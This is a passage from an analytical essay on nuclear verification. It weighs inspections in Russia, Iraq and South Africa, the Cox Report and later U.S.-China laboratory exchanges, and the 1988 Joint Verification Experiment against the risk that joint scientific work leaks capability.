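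By then the two governments had agreed to halt inspections because of COVID-19. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia prohibited them, complaining that it did not have equal access to American sites. It also called off a meeting of the commission that November, the Arms Control Association reported. On 31 January 2023 the US State Department accused Russia of violating New START, for the first time since the treaty took effect, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). Russia formally suspended its participation on 28 February. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

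The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) records Russia's refusal of inspections as a violation in itself, whatever Russia was doing with its warheads. But the refusal was weak evidence that Russia was hiding warheads, because a state with other reasons to refuse may do so whatever it is able to build. Russia had a political reason, since it was at war in Ukraine and accused Western countries of seeking its defeat. American officials thought that Russia had probably been under the treaty limit at the end of 2022, months after it began refusing inspections, and two years later they had "high confidence" that it had not gone far above the limit.

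The halt made Russian forces harder to judge. The State Department said that the declarations and inspections had supplied information that satellites alone could not, but that restoring them would not have removed all doubt about the number of warheads. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told Dumbacher that the inspections had helped American intelligence understand Russia's forces and their structure. Michael Elliott, who represented the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the negotiations, expected estimates to widen from narrow figures to "a range of possibilities".

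This testimony suggests that inspectors who were only checking compliance also improved estimates of capability. But neither man said how much wider the estimates had become or would become, and Elliott had helped to negotiate the treaty.

### What inspectors missed and found in Iraq

Iraq provides the strongest evidence against routine inspection and some of the strongest for inspection with wider powers. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to build nuclear weapons and accepting safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for civilian nuclear material. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year. They visited little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by a former member of the agency's inspection staff.

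Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists had been working since 1982 on ways to enrich uranium. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, and a bomb needs a much higher share of the lighter uranium-235. Their main method was to fire a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the two kinds land in different places.

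Davis and Kay (1992), two of the inspectors who later uncovered this work, explained in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* why the IAEA had missed it. Safeguards covered the nuclear material Iraq had declared, not whole facilities. The agency had the authority to call for special inspections but had never used it, and no treaty member had asked it to do so in Iraq.

Intelligence agencies and independent experts had also overlooked the magnetic method, which the United States had abandoned after the 1940s. Foreigners who dealt with the programme directly did not expose it either. A Yugoslav firm put up the buildings of the main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, and European foundries cast iron cores for the magnets to specifications that Iraq had chosen to avoid suspicion. These were commercial contracts, not joint research, but they show that a host can divide a project so that its partners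 learn little about its purpose.

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much stronger powers. On paper, they could enter any site in the country and stop all movement in or out. Governments also passed them intelligence, which the IAEA had previously avoided using. Iraq first declared that it had nothing that the Council's demands covered, then submitted a short list.

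The first team saw far more electrical equipment at Tarmiya than the factory Iraq described would have needed. Around the same time, a defector said he had worked on a huge magnetic enrichment project. Satellites and aircraft then detected trucks moving large metal discs around the country.

On 23 June inspectors followed this equipment to a military camp, where guards kept them out for three days. By the time they got in, it had gone. On 28 June they arrived at another camp without warning. Guards again refused to let them inspect it but allowed some of them to climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Other inspectors drove round and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them.

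The pictures and the refusal made denial very difficult. On 7 July Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme, and on 18 July the IAEA's governing board found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement, as the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) records. Iraq also admitted having nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported.

The inspectors could then estimate what Iraq had been able to do. Tarmiya had room for 70 separators, eight of which were running when the war began. Iraq said it had made about 600 grams of uranium there, enriched to an average of 4 percent, but it wanted weapons material with over 90 percent uranium-235. At its planned output, the plant could have produced 15 to 30 kilograms of that material a year, enough for one or two bombs. Davis and Kay did not know whether the Iraqis could have got all 70 machines to work. After long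 interviews, though, they judged the engineers and physicists to be excellent and thought they had already solved the relevant problems in their prototypes. Inspectors can therefore assess skill, the supposed advantage of joint work, if they have the right to question people and the expertise to understand the answers.

Few governments would accept inspections on these terms. Iraq agreed to them after losing a war, and even then it obstructed them for months. It is hard to imagine the United States, Russia or China granting a rival anything similar. The Additional Protocol, a more modest result, gives the IAEA more information and wider access in states that accept it. It grew out of the agency's experience in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea, according to interviews with the inspector Demetrius Perricos published by PNNL, an American national laboratory.

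The contrast between weak and strong inspection powers appeared again after the Security Council's inspections in Iraq ended in 1998. The IAEA continued to check sealed uranium there, but its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, warned that these routine visits did "not serve as a substitute" for the Council's inspections. Inspectors with broad powers returned in late 2002. By late January 2003 they had carried out 139 nuclear inspections at about 106 locations, and ElBaradei reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, though the agency was still investigating several issues. The United States invaded in March, partly because of claims that Iraq had revived the programme. American searchers then found no revived programme, so the inspectors had been right on this question.

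### South Africa's uranium account

South Africa's government had given up its nuclear weapons and wanted other countries to believe it. It had built six bombs and made the uranium core for a seventh, then secretly dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, inspectors arrived that November and found about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which led them to suspect that there had been a weapons programme. President F. W. de Klerk confirmed it on 24 March 1993.

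The inspectors then had to judge whether South Africa had kept anything back. Their main tool was a material balance. An enrichment plant only moves uranium-235 from one batch of uranium to another, so the amount in the uranium that enters the plant should equal the amount in the product plus the amount in the waste.

A plant that has used 100 tonnes of natural uranium has taken in about 711 kilograms of uranium-235. If the owner declares a product containing 300 kilograms of it, the waste should contain the other 411. If inspectors find only 380, the owner may have hidden up to 31 kilograms in undeclared product. But an error of only 0.02 percentage points in measuring the uranium-235 in nearly 100 tonnes of waste would shift the result by about 20 kilograms, enough for a bomb by the standard Davis and Kay used for Iraq.

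By September 1993 the IAEA had made 22 trips to South Africa and more than 150 inspections, according to *The Denuclearization of Africa* (IAEA, 1993). Its first uranium accounts did not balance for either of the country's two enrichment plants. Inspectors went back four times and examined thousands of operating records from the pilot plant, which had made the weapons material. Some of these records described chemical losses peculiar to that plant. The gap shrank until it was within the normal uncertainty for such accounts. The inspectors also calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced while it ran, and the result matched the amount South Africa had declared.

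Other checks supported the same conclusion. Transfer records indicated that the bomb makers had returned all the highly enriched uranium they received. Identification numbers on surviving weapon parts matched those in the logbooks. South Africa let the inspectors into every place they asked to see, including some it had not listed.

But the evidence had gaps. Officials had finished destroying most of the weapons documents the day before de Klerk's announcement. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the programme, and the account for the second enrichment plant, which had been built to make reactor fuel, still did not balance. The agency therefore said only that the evidence was "consistent with" South Africa's declaration and that it had no indication of undeclared sites.

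Much of the evidence also came from the host. South Africa, like Artsimovich in the fusion case, wanted outsiders to reach the right answer, so its cooperation does not show how inspectors would fare against a government trying to mislead them. But to deceive the inspectors, South Africa would have had to forge years of operating records that agreed with one another and with the uranium the inspectors measured, which is much harder than giving a visiting scientist a good impression for a week.

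### A ceiling on capability

Inspection can establish an upper limit on a country's capability as well as verify its compliance. South Africa's weapon designers, however talented, could not make more bombs than their uranium allowed, and the inspectors' material balance gave a reasonable estimate of how much uranium that was. The common objection that inspection verifies compliance but leaves capability unknown is largely true of New START, since a country could pass every warhead count while it designed something better.

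A ceiling on the number of bombs does not measure ability. South Africa's engineers still knew how to build the weapons they had taken apart, and they had studied more advanced designs. With new material they could have started again, so the IAEA discussed how to keep checking that they did not.

The ceiling also depends on inspectors knowing about all the material. Before 1991, Iraq had 400 tonnes of unreported uranium, which even a perfect balance for the declared material would not have revealed. Inspection can limit what a rival does when the work requires a scarce ingredient that must pass through places inspectors can watch. It could not have limited the sapphire measurements in Moscow, because the scarce ingredient there was skill.

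## The view that joint work gives away more than it reveals

Joint work is supposed to reveal skill that inspectors have trouble measuring. Critics object that people who watch a skill closely enough to judge it may also learn it, as the Glasgow physicists did with sapphire. If rival weapons laboratories worked together, the more advanced one would lose part of its lead by demonstrating its skill.

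On this view, the weaker partner gains more because it has more to learn. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, accepts that this was true of China, although he favoured working with it. He writes that Russian weapons scientists were the Americans' peers, but China had carried out only 45 or 46 nuclear tests before it stopped testing, compared with 1,054 by the United States.

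Visitors may also collect information for their governments. Of the five Americans who toured China's nuclear test site in 1990, three worked in intelligence, and their hosts knew this. If a government later ends a programme, the visitors still know what they learned, while its own estimate of the rival's capabilities goes out of date.

### The transparency–security trade-off

Arms control has a similar problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the monitoring needed to verify an agreement often reveals too much else, a problem they call the transparency–security trade-off. For example, inspectors who check a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

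In their model, one state could secretly build new weapons and another wants to catch it if it does. In any period the secret programme succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, monitoring exposes it with probability τ. Leaving out a discount for later payoffs, the first state has no reason to cheat in secret if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

S is the most the other state can offer a potential cheater for keeping the agreement, which the cheater loses if it is caught. G is how much more the cheater values having the new weapons than being caught, and k is the cost of the attempt. If λ is 0.2, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1, monitoring has to catch at least 37.5 percent of attempts. This minimum rises if the weapons are quicker to build or would make more difference in a war.

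The amount of monitoring also has a maximum. As the monitoring state sees more, it learns more about the other's defences, until it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum amount of monitoring is no higher than the maximum. If monitoring revealed only cheating, some level of it would always suit both states.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in several negotiations. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of its forces partly because inspectors would have seen that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which they could count from spies' reports and newspapers without inspections.

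In Iraq, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected his life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not put Saddam in danger, Iraq would have accepted them in full and avoided the 2003 war. The first claim is more convincing than the second, since the inspections of 2002–03 did not prevent the invasion.

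The United States and the Soviet Union avoided the problem in their 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. The final treaty gave American inspectors access to one Soviet missile factory, where a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

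Managed access of this kind is much harder to arrange for joint work, because the partners learn about each other by watching each other work. A government also cannot take back a technique once its partner has learned it, though it can repair an exposed weak point in its defences.

The same reasoning gives a minimum and a maximum length for a joint project. Suppose, using invented numbers, that laboratory A is ahead of laboratory B and wants to know how long B would need to build a certain device. A's estimate could be wrong by nine months either way. Each month of joint work reduces that error by one month, and A needs to get it down to three, so the project must last at least six months. But B also learns enough each month to finish its device half a month sooner, and A's government will accept losing up to four months of A's lead. The project can therefore last up to eight months.

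If B learned twice as fast, A would reach its limit after four months, before it had learned what it wanted to know, and no project of any length would be worthwhile. If A's error grew by two months a year after the project ended, it would be back at nine months after three years, while B would keep everything it had learned. The exchange would be better for A if B were also ahead in something, as the Russians at Sarov were in explosive generators.

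### The Cox Report

Chinese scientists began visiting American weapons laboratories in the 1970s to see unclassified research. Yu Min, known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb, visited Los Alamos in June 1988. The US government approved a lab-to-lab programme with China in 1994, but confined it to subjects such as protecting nuclear material and verifying agreements. Joint projects began in 1997. The most important was a week-long demonstration, held in Beijing in June 1998, of equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

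In the same year the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to find out whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October it extended the inquiry to the weapons laboratories. The committee's Republicans and Democrats approved its report unanimously, and a declassified version came out on 25 May 1999.

*China* (Kan, 2000), a study for the Congressional Research Service, summarises the committee's claims. The committee said that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on ballistic missiles. The most advanced was the W88, a compact warhead for submarine missiles. China had also obtained information on the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation. The committee said the thefts had given China design information "on a par with our own" and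 helped it test a new generation of small warheads between 1992 and 1996. It said China could start producing these warheads within a decade.

An important piece of evidence was a secret Chinese document that a stranger brought to the CIA in 1995. It contained design information on the W88 and technical information on five other warheads. The committee said Chinese intelligence had directed this person, which raised the question of why China would want the United States to have the document. China might have hoped to make its weapons look more formidable or to set off a disruptive spy hunt. In either case, it would have been choosing what to reveal.

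The committee said that China collected information by talking to laboratory scientists and reading their publications as well as by spying. One clear leak through scientific contact came from Peter Lee, who had worked at Los Alamos. He admitted that during a visit in 1985 he told Chinese nuclear scientists about classified work that used lasers to simulate thermonuclear explosions. His lawyer said that Lee had wanted to help them and to improve his reputation in China. Critics of exchanges fear this kind of lapse, although the government declassified the laser information in 1993.

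The case against the joint programme itself was much weaker. American investigators thought the W88 information had leaked between 1984 and 1988, at least six years before the programme began. Earlier visits could have played a part, but the suspects in the publicly known cases were American laboratory employees. Kan notes that foreign visitors were reportedly not the main concern.

One of those employees was Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos. The laboratory dismissed him in March 1999, two days after the New York Times reported that China had stolen secrets there. Prosecutors charged him that December with mishandling nuclear weapons information, but not with espionage, and persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge released him with an apology. Hecker still considers Lee's security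 violations egregious. The Times later admitted flaws in its coverage. By then investigators had shifted their attention to the Pentagon and its contractors, because they had concluded that China had obtained more missile secrets than nuclear ones.

### After the break

The Cox Report ended the lab-to-lab programme. China broke off contact with the American laboratories for several years, and US agencies and Congress strongly discouraged attempts to renew it. Civilian institutes later resumed work on nuclear security, but the weapons scientists mostly stayed away.

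Starting in 2004, Hecker tried to revive the cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese weapons research, wanted a letter from Washington saying that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of the US nuclear weapons agency, could get other officials to agree that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial. China continued to work with Russia's weapons institutes, so it still had an experienced partner after the break.

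### How much had China gained?

The US intelligence agencies had already made their own assessment with experts from the weapons laboratories. They concluded that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons by helping it avoid less promising designs (CIA, *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment*, 1999). But they saw no resulting change in the nuclear forces China had deployed.

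Admiral David Jeremiah led an outside panel that reviewed the assessment and agreed with it. In the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999), the panel also called for a separate "net assessment" of American contacts with Chinese and Russian weapons specialists. It warned that worry about secrets should not obscure the value of those contacts in dealing with issues such as weapons safety and the spread of nuclear weapons.

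Four scholars at Stanford University published a sharper criticism of the Cox Report that December. One of them, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, wrote that the report's claims of theft were largely unsupported and that it had overstated the damage or failed to state it at all. He argued that if China did field new warheads, no one could tell how much they owed to theft, published work or China's own designers. The group also said the committee had got some important facts wrong.

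Nicholas Rostow, who had worked for the committee, replied with a list of 50 alleged errors in the Stanford essays. He said the committee had based almost all its important findings on classified information. If so, outside readers cannot check them. Panofsky was not a neutral judge either, because he had built close ties with Chinese physicists over many years.

A presidential advisory board led by former senator Warren Rudman reviewed more than 700 documents and rejected both the idea that China had learned very little and the idea that it had nearly duplicated the W88. It warned that Chinese intelligence had become very good at drawing information out of unwary laboratory staff through innocent-looking conversation. But the board thought the programme for foreign visitors was valuable and wanted it to continue.

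The physicist Gordon Prather attacked the exchanges on different grounds. In a July 1999 report, he doubted the Cox committee's findings about espionage. He thought China hardly needed spies, because the Clinton administration had declassified so much and had brought Chinese weapons scientists into contact with American ones.

### The "how" and the "what"

In his 2026 history, Hecker rejects the belief that China built its arsenal mainly by theft. He thinks China was more interested in how the United States ran its science than in what its weapons looked like. He writes that information about the "what" has "a short half-life", "whereas learning the 'how' could last forever".

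He has some direct evidence. In October 1981 Fang Yi, a Chinese vice premier, asked Louis Rosen, who ran a large particle accelerator at Los Alamos, how China could catch up with Western science. Rosen told him to send hundreds of the brightest young scientists abroad each year, for at least a year each, so they could absorb the environment in which science prospers. Fang asked whether Los Alamos would take some, and Rosen persuaded Washington to agree. One early guest, Sun Zuxun, later led the group that laid the foundations of China's system for accounting for nuclear material.

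Scientists who returned from the United States to China's weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, brought back stricter experimental habits and the practice of checking computer codes against experiments. The academy then adopted the American approach to maintaining weapons without nuclear tests, which combines old test data with simulations and new laboratory experiments. Hecker judges that it is now competitive in most of the technologies involved, though it still has far less test data. The academy also set up a graduate school, which had 1,266 students in 2021, partly to keep tacit knowledge from being lost as older designers retire.

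This answers the charge that China simply copied American warheads, but not the broader objection to joint work, which it in some ways strengthens. Better ways of working are more useful than a stolen drawing because they help with every weapon rather than one, and Collins's sapphire study suggests that such skills pass most easily between people in the same room. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the academy, told Hecker that cooperation would let China improve its basic science at lower cost.

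Two facts weaken the critics' conclusion, though. China had several ways to learn the "how", including the thousands of its students at American universities, so closing the laboratories' small programme could do little to stop China learning it. And the academy made most of its progress after contact ended, when the Americans had lost what Hecker calls one of their few windows into Chinese weapons work. Hecker is a former laboratory director who proposed the programme, and he infers much of China's purpose in hindsight, but he had no obvious reason to emphasise how much China learned.

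### Open research and *Containment Breach*

Americans had debated the same risk in scientific exchanges with the Soviet Union. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, published *Scientific Communication and National Security*. After briefings from intelligence agencies, the panel concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of useful American technology, but that little of it had come through universities and open scientific exchange. The panel recommended leaving most research open and restricting only a few areas close to military use. A presidential directive in 1985 adopted the general principle that basic research should stay unrestricted.

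The critics now think this policy is out of date. In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China and a second congressional committee published *Containment Breach*, a report on research funded by the US Energy Department, which runs the weapons laboratories. *Containment Breach* counts about 4,350 papers between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged the department's support and involved Chinese institutions. About half involved what the report classes as China's defence research and industrial base. Nearly 2,000 Chinese nationals were working in the department's laboratories in 2025.

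These figures show how much contact there was, but not how much military knowledge was passed on. The committee defines the defence base broadly. It includes Tsinghua University, one of China's leading general universities, because a defence agency helps to run it. Some papers acknowledge a laboratory's general operating contract, which makes it hard to tell what support the research received.

The careers of returning scientists provide more direct evidence. Researchers following up a 2017 Chinese article about a "Los Alamos Club" identified more than 160 people who had worked at the laboratory and gone back to China, some to military programmes. According to the article, one of them, Chen Shiyi, played a central part in developing a hypersonic glide vehicle. This supports the view that people take their skills with them when they move, though it doesn't show which skills the scientists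 acquired at Los Alamos.

The committee also describes three American professors with long-standing Chinese partnerships. One worked with a high-pressure research centre under China's weapons academy and appeared on its website with a staff email address. That shows a close connection, but not that she passed on anything useful for weapons. In the second case, Chinese news articles linked a scientist's work on nitrogen to a new generation of nuclear weapons, but such articles are poor evidence about secret weapons research.

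The third case is stronger. According to a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a professor's 12-year partnership with a university in Wuhan helped China develop materials for advanced weapons. The document was written to praise a foreign partner and may exaggerate, but it shows that the Chinese side wanted military benefits from the work and believed it had received some.

The committee reported that several Energy Department officials told it they wanted Chinese researchers to see how advanced the American laboratories were and tell their colleagues at home. The committee called this "stunningly naïve". The officials' argument would make sense if visitors could see the results without learning the methods, but people who work in a laboratory for a year or more usually learn both.

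Hecker thinks *Containment Breach* sounds alarmingly like the Cox Report and ignores how far China has already caught up. The select committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, had introduced a bill to cut off research funding for many such partnerships. The House passed it, but it did not become part of the annual defence bill, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *China exploits US-funded research on nuclear technology, a congressional report says*. Scientists had objected that Moolenaar's bill was too broad.

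### Counting both sides

None of the seven main findings in *Containment Breach* concerns what American researchers learned from their Chinese partners. Hecker describes the benefits to the United States in detail but cannot put a figure on China's gains. The net assessment that the Jeremiah panel wanted would have to cover both countries' gains. For each kind of contact, it would have to show what China could do afterwards that it could not do before, and how soon China could have done it alone. It would also have to show which American estimates of China changed because of the contacts, whether later evidence confirmed the new estimates, and how much safer China's nuclear material became.

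By June 1999 the Carnegie Endowment (1999) was complaining that the official damage assessment had disappeared in a "political firestorm". Hecker says that the government ignored the panel's advice about contacts, and his history of those contacts cites no net assessment. *Containment Breach* mentions a more recent study of security weaknesses at the Energy Department's laboratories, but that study covered only the risks, and the department's intelligence chief classified it.

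A net assessment might not produce a firm total even if the government published it. In 1999, the intelligence agencies had access to the most sensitive American files and still could not determine how much of China's progress came from espionage, contact with foreign scientists, published work or its own research.

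## The view that joint work prepares the way for inspection

Another defence of joint work is that it prepares the way for formal inspection, an argument that doesn't depend on which side learns more about the other's weapons. Before a treaty can give inspectors the right to measure something, the two governments have to agree on an instrument, how to use it and how to read the result. Neither will take the other's word, and each suspects that the other's equipment will record more than it should. Scientists who try out the equipment together can settle such questions by experiment, and diplomats can then write the tested procedure into the treaty. The treaty gives the rivals a formal right to measure that doesn't depend on the host's goodwill at each visit.

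The best example is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet weapons scientists each measured one of the other side's nuclear tests. Two years later, the US Senate approved a treaty that had been pending since 1974.

### A dispute about rock

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons and Nixon offered 100 in Moscow, but the defence secretary insisted on at least 150, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits.

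Both governments said they were observing the treaty, although the Senate had not approved it. They estimated each other's yields from seismic waves, using a formula of the form

M = A + B log q + correction

M is the magnitude of the seismic signal and q is the yield in kilotons. American analysts worked out A and B from tests in Nevada and the Sahara. The hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the energy, but the old, cold rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits it well. The same bomb therefore gives a stronger signal there, and the correction has to allow for this. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, the uncorrected Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

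In 1977 the scientific panel advising the US Air Force's monitoring centre accepted that its estimates of Soviet test yields needed correcting but, to avoid underestimating them, chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. Some Soviet tests therefore still appeared to exceed the limit, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations. *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a paper by critics of the agreement, treated the violations as fact.

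The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might have best yield estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. About as many American tests also had estimates above the limit when analysts treated them the same way. With any imperfect instrument, some tests at the limit will seem to be over it.

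The dispute also affected estimates of capability, because the size of a test is a clue to the power of the warheads it helps to develop. Sykes argued in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (1987) that Americans had generally overestimated the power of Soviet warheads, and that the treaty had restrained Soviet development.

One well-measured explosion at Semipalatinsk would have reduced the confusion. The treaty required each side to give the other the yields of two tests in each geologically distinct area, but only once it was ratified. It remained unratified, and the two governments did not exchange this data until June 1988, more than 12 years after the limit took effect.

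### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Private scientists were the first to get instruments near the test site. In May 1986 NRDC, the environmental group that later organised the Sary Shagan visit, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around it, and the first began operating that July. *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (Амрамина и Пилипенко, 2018), a Russian history of the project, places the stations 200 to 300 kilometres from the site. The Soviet hosts let the Americans choose the locations and gave them geological data, but kept them out of the test site. When Soviet seismologists came to choose matching locations that November, the US State Department would not let them enter Nevada.

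In 1987 the hosts set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tonnes to test the equipment. Two minutes before one of them, the recording pen began to move, and many watching thought the blast had come early. An American seismologist, Holly Eissler, recognised the movement as a distant earthquake. The explosion went off on schedule, and its signal arrived about 25 seconds later.

The stations could detect explosions as small as 0.01 kilotons, far below the treaty limit. Their data also showed that a blast in Kazakhstan would produce seismic waves more than twice as large as those from an equal blast in Nevada, measured at the same distance. But Amramina and Pilipenko concede that specialists already knew most of the results. In their view, the project's main achievement was to show politicians and the public what seismology could do.

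The Soviet side also learned how its equipment compared with American equipment. In a 1986 report, its Institute of Physics of the Earth judged that American instruments performed about as well as the best Soviet ones but were considerably ahead in technology and readiness for use. The institute had already worked with a design bureau in Georgia on a digital station, and the two now upgraded it to match the American instruments. Soviet scientists later installed it beside American equipment at one of the stations around the Nevada site. The project thus helped the Soviet Union close a technological gap, though both countries wanted better instruments in this field.

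In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 official American seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from the country. The next year, a group of American universities negotiated its own agreement with the Soviet Academy, and by 1993 a permanent network was growing on both sides.

### From a shock wave to a yield

The Reagan administration preferred the cable method that Eilers described, known as CORRTEX. Los Alamos had first used it on an American test in 1976. Workers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the nuclear device and lower the cable down it, past the depth of the explosion. The shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it, first at the nearest point and then higher up. Electrical pulses sent down the cable bounce back from the crushed point, and the time they take shows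 how much cable is left. Scientists use that length to calculate how far the shock wave has travelled.

A bigger explosion drives the wave outwards faster. The Office of Technology Assessment gives a formula that Los Alamos fitted to past tests, which simplifies to

R = 6.29 × W^0.175 × t^0.475

R is the distance of the shock front from the centre in metres, W is the yield in kilotons and t is the time in milliseconds. One millisecond after the explosion, the front should be about 15.1 metres out if the yield is 150 kilotons and about 17.1 metres out if it is 300 kilotons. Because doubling the yield moves the front only two metres, an error of one metre in the cable's position can shift the estimated yield by about 50 kilotons.

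The formula works only for a few milliseconds and only in some kinds of rock. In one American test with an announced yield of 62 kilotons, different parts of the record gave estimates from 45 to 175 kilotons, and analysts had to use their experience to judge which part to trust.

The administration said CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so the true yield should lie between the reading divided by 1.3 and the reading multiplied by 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismic stations could do about as well once someone had calibrated the Soviet site. CORRTEX also requires the host to announce a test and let foreigners drill beside it, so it cannot detect a secret explosion.

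### Kearsarge and Shagan

Talks on checking the treaty opened in Geneva in 1986. The Americans proposed using CORRTEX, and the Soviets proposed seismic methods. Eilers, of Los Alamos, recalled in Los Alamos Science that for a year and a half the delegations "basically look[ed] at one another across the table". In September 1987 the two foreign ministers proposed full-scale negotiations leading to joint experiments.

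The teams toured each other's test sites in January 1988. The visitors to Semipalatinsk were the first Americans to set foot on a Soviet test site. In Nevada, a drill bit ten feet across impressed the Soviet visitors, who could drill holes only three feet wide at home.

Both teams then had to agree on the properties of the rock. They took samples from near the planned explosions, measured how shock waves passed through them and used the results in computer models. Shaner, who advised the American team, remembered fearing that the two sides' measurements and models would differ too much for them to agree on a yield. In July they compared their first rock measurements, which matched so well that both sides were relieved. This joint work removed a likely cause of later disputes, since two governments could read the same cable record and still calculate different yields if they disagreed about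 the rock.

The American test, Kearsarge, took place on 17 August. Eilers says the two sides' results agreed well, but Van der Vink and Paine cite a Washington Post report that CORRTEX had measured 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit it was meant to help verify. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. The American ambassador said that the yield was clearly below the limit and that neither side had a problem with it. He was probably right, since the CORRTEX figures exceeded the limit by less than the method's margin of error, but seismologists had been making the same point about Soviet tests for years.

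The Soviet test, Shagan, followed on 14 September. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) put its yield at 113 kilotons from seismic signals alone. The Office of Technology Assessment had noted in May that calibrating the Soviet site would improve estimates of past explosions as well as future ones. One shared measurement could therefore improve American estimates of two decades of Soviet tests, probably its main contribution to knowledge of Soviet capability.

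In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling violations "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. One would expect this shift if the calibration had changed minds, but several earlier reviews had already found no technical basis for the accusation.

### Filters and oscilloscopes

The CORRTEX cables might have picked up the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion, which the Office of Technology Assessment warned could reveal sensitive details of the device's design and performance. Jointly designed equipment, known as anti-intrusiveness devices, would prevent this. The two sides were still negotiating over the equipment in October 1990, when Mikhailov, by then a deputy minister, spent three days on the details in Moscow.

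The devices are the best answer in this case to the objection that joint work reveals too much. Scientists from both sides designed them together to prevent leaks, so each side could trust the protection. Some leakage was probably unavoidable, since discussing what a filter must block gives the other side some idea of what is worth hiding.

Mikhailov had sent two oscilloscopes to Nevada that could follow signals of up to 7 gigahertz (seven billion cycles a second), and he was eager to show one to Hecker in the Soviet instrument trailer. His institute in Moscow, which made instruments for many Soviet nuclear tests, had developed it. The oscilloscope suggested that Soviet scientists could record their own weapons tests well, but Mikhailov had chosen what the Americans would see.

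In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol, which allowed on-site measurements and let each side use three seismic stations in the other's country. The Senate approved the treaty without opposition on 25 September. The Soviet Union carried out its last test a month later, before the treaty came into force, so the Americans never used their long-sought right to measure a Soviet weapons test on site. The two sides applied the procedures to three American tests, and visiting scientists measured the yield of one of them, Junction, in 1992.

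### A warhead on the Black Sea

Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist who ran the seismic project, next tried to repeat its success with warheads. The two governments were arguing about nuclear cruise missiles on ships and how to check a limit on them. In December 1987 they had agreed to conduct joint experiments but had not held any. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran 2011) describes how he arranged one with Velikhov instead. Khariton, the veteran head of the Sarov weapons institute, objected strenuously to lending a warhead, but Mikhail Gorbachev ordered him to provide it.

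On 5 July 1989 the Soviet cruiser Slava lay off Yalta with a single nuclear missile in its launch tubes. Uranium and plutonium give off gamma rays of characteristic energies, so a detector that can separate those energies can identify both elements. The Americans placed their detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. A KGB officer watched them to enforce a ten-minute limit, but they collected about 24 minutes of data by adding periods for "setup" and "calibration".

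The detector found both uranium-235 and plutonium-239. It would not have worked from much further away or through heavy shielding, so the experiment also showed the limits of the method. Four other results concerned Soviet capability:

- A trace of thallium-208 indicated that the uranium had been inside a reactor before enrichment.
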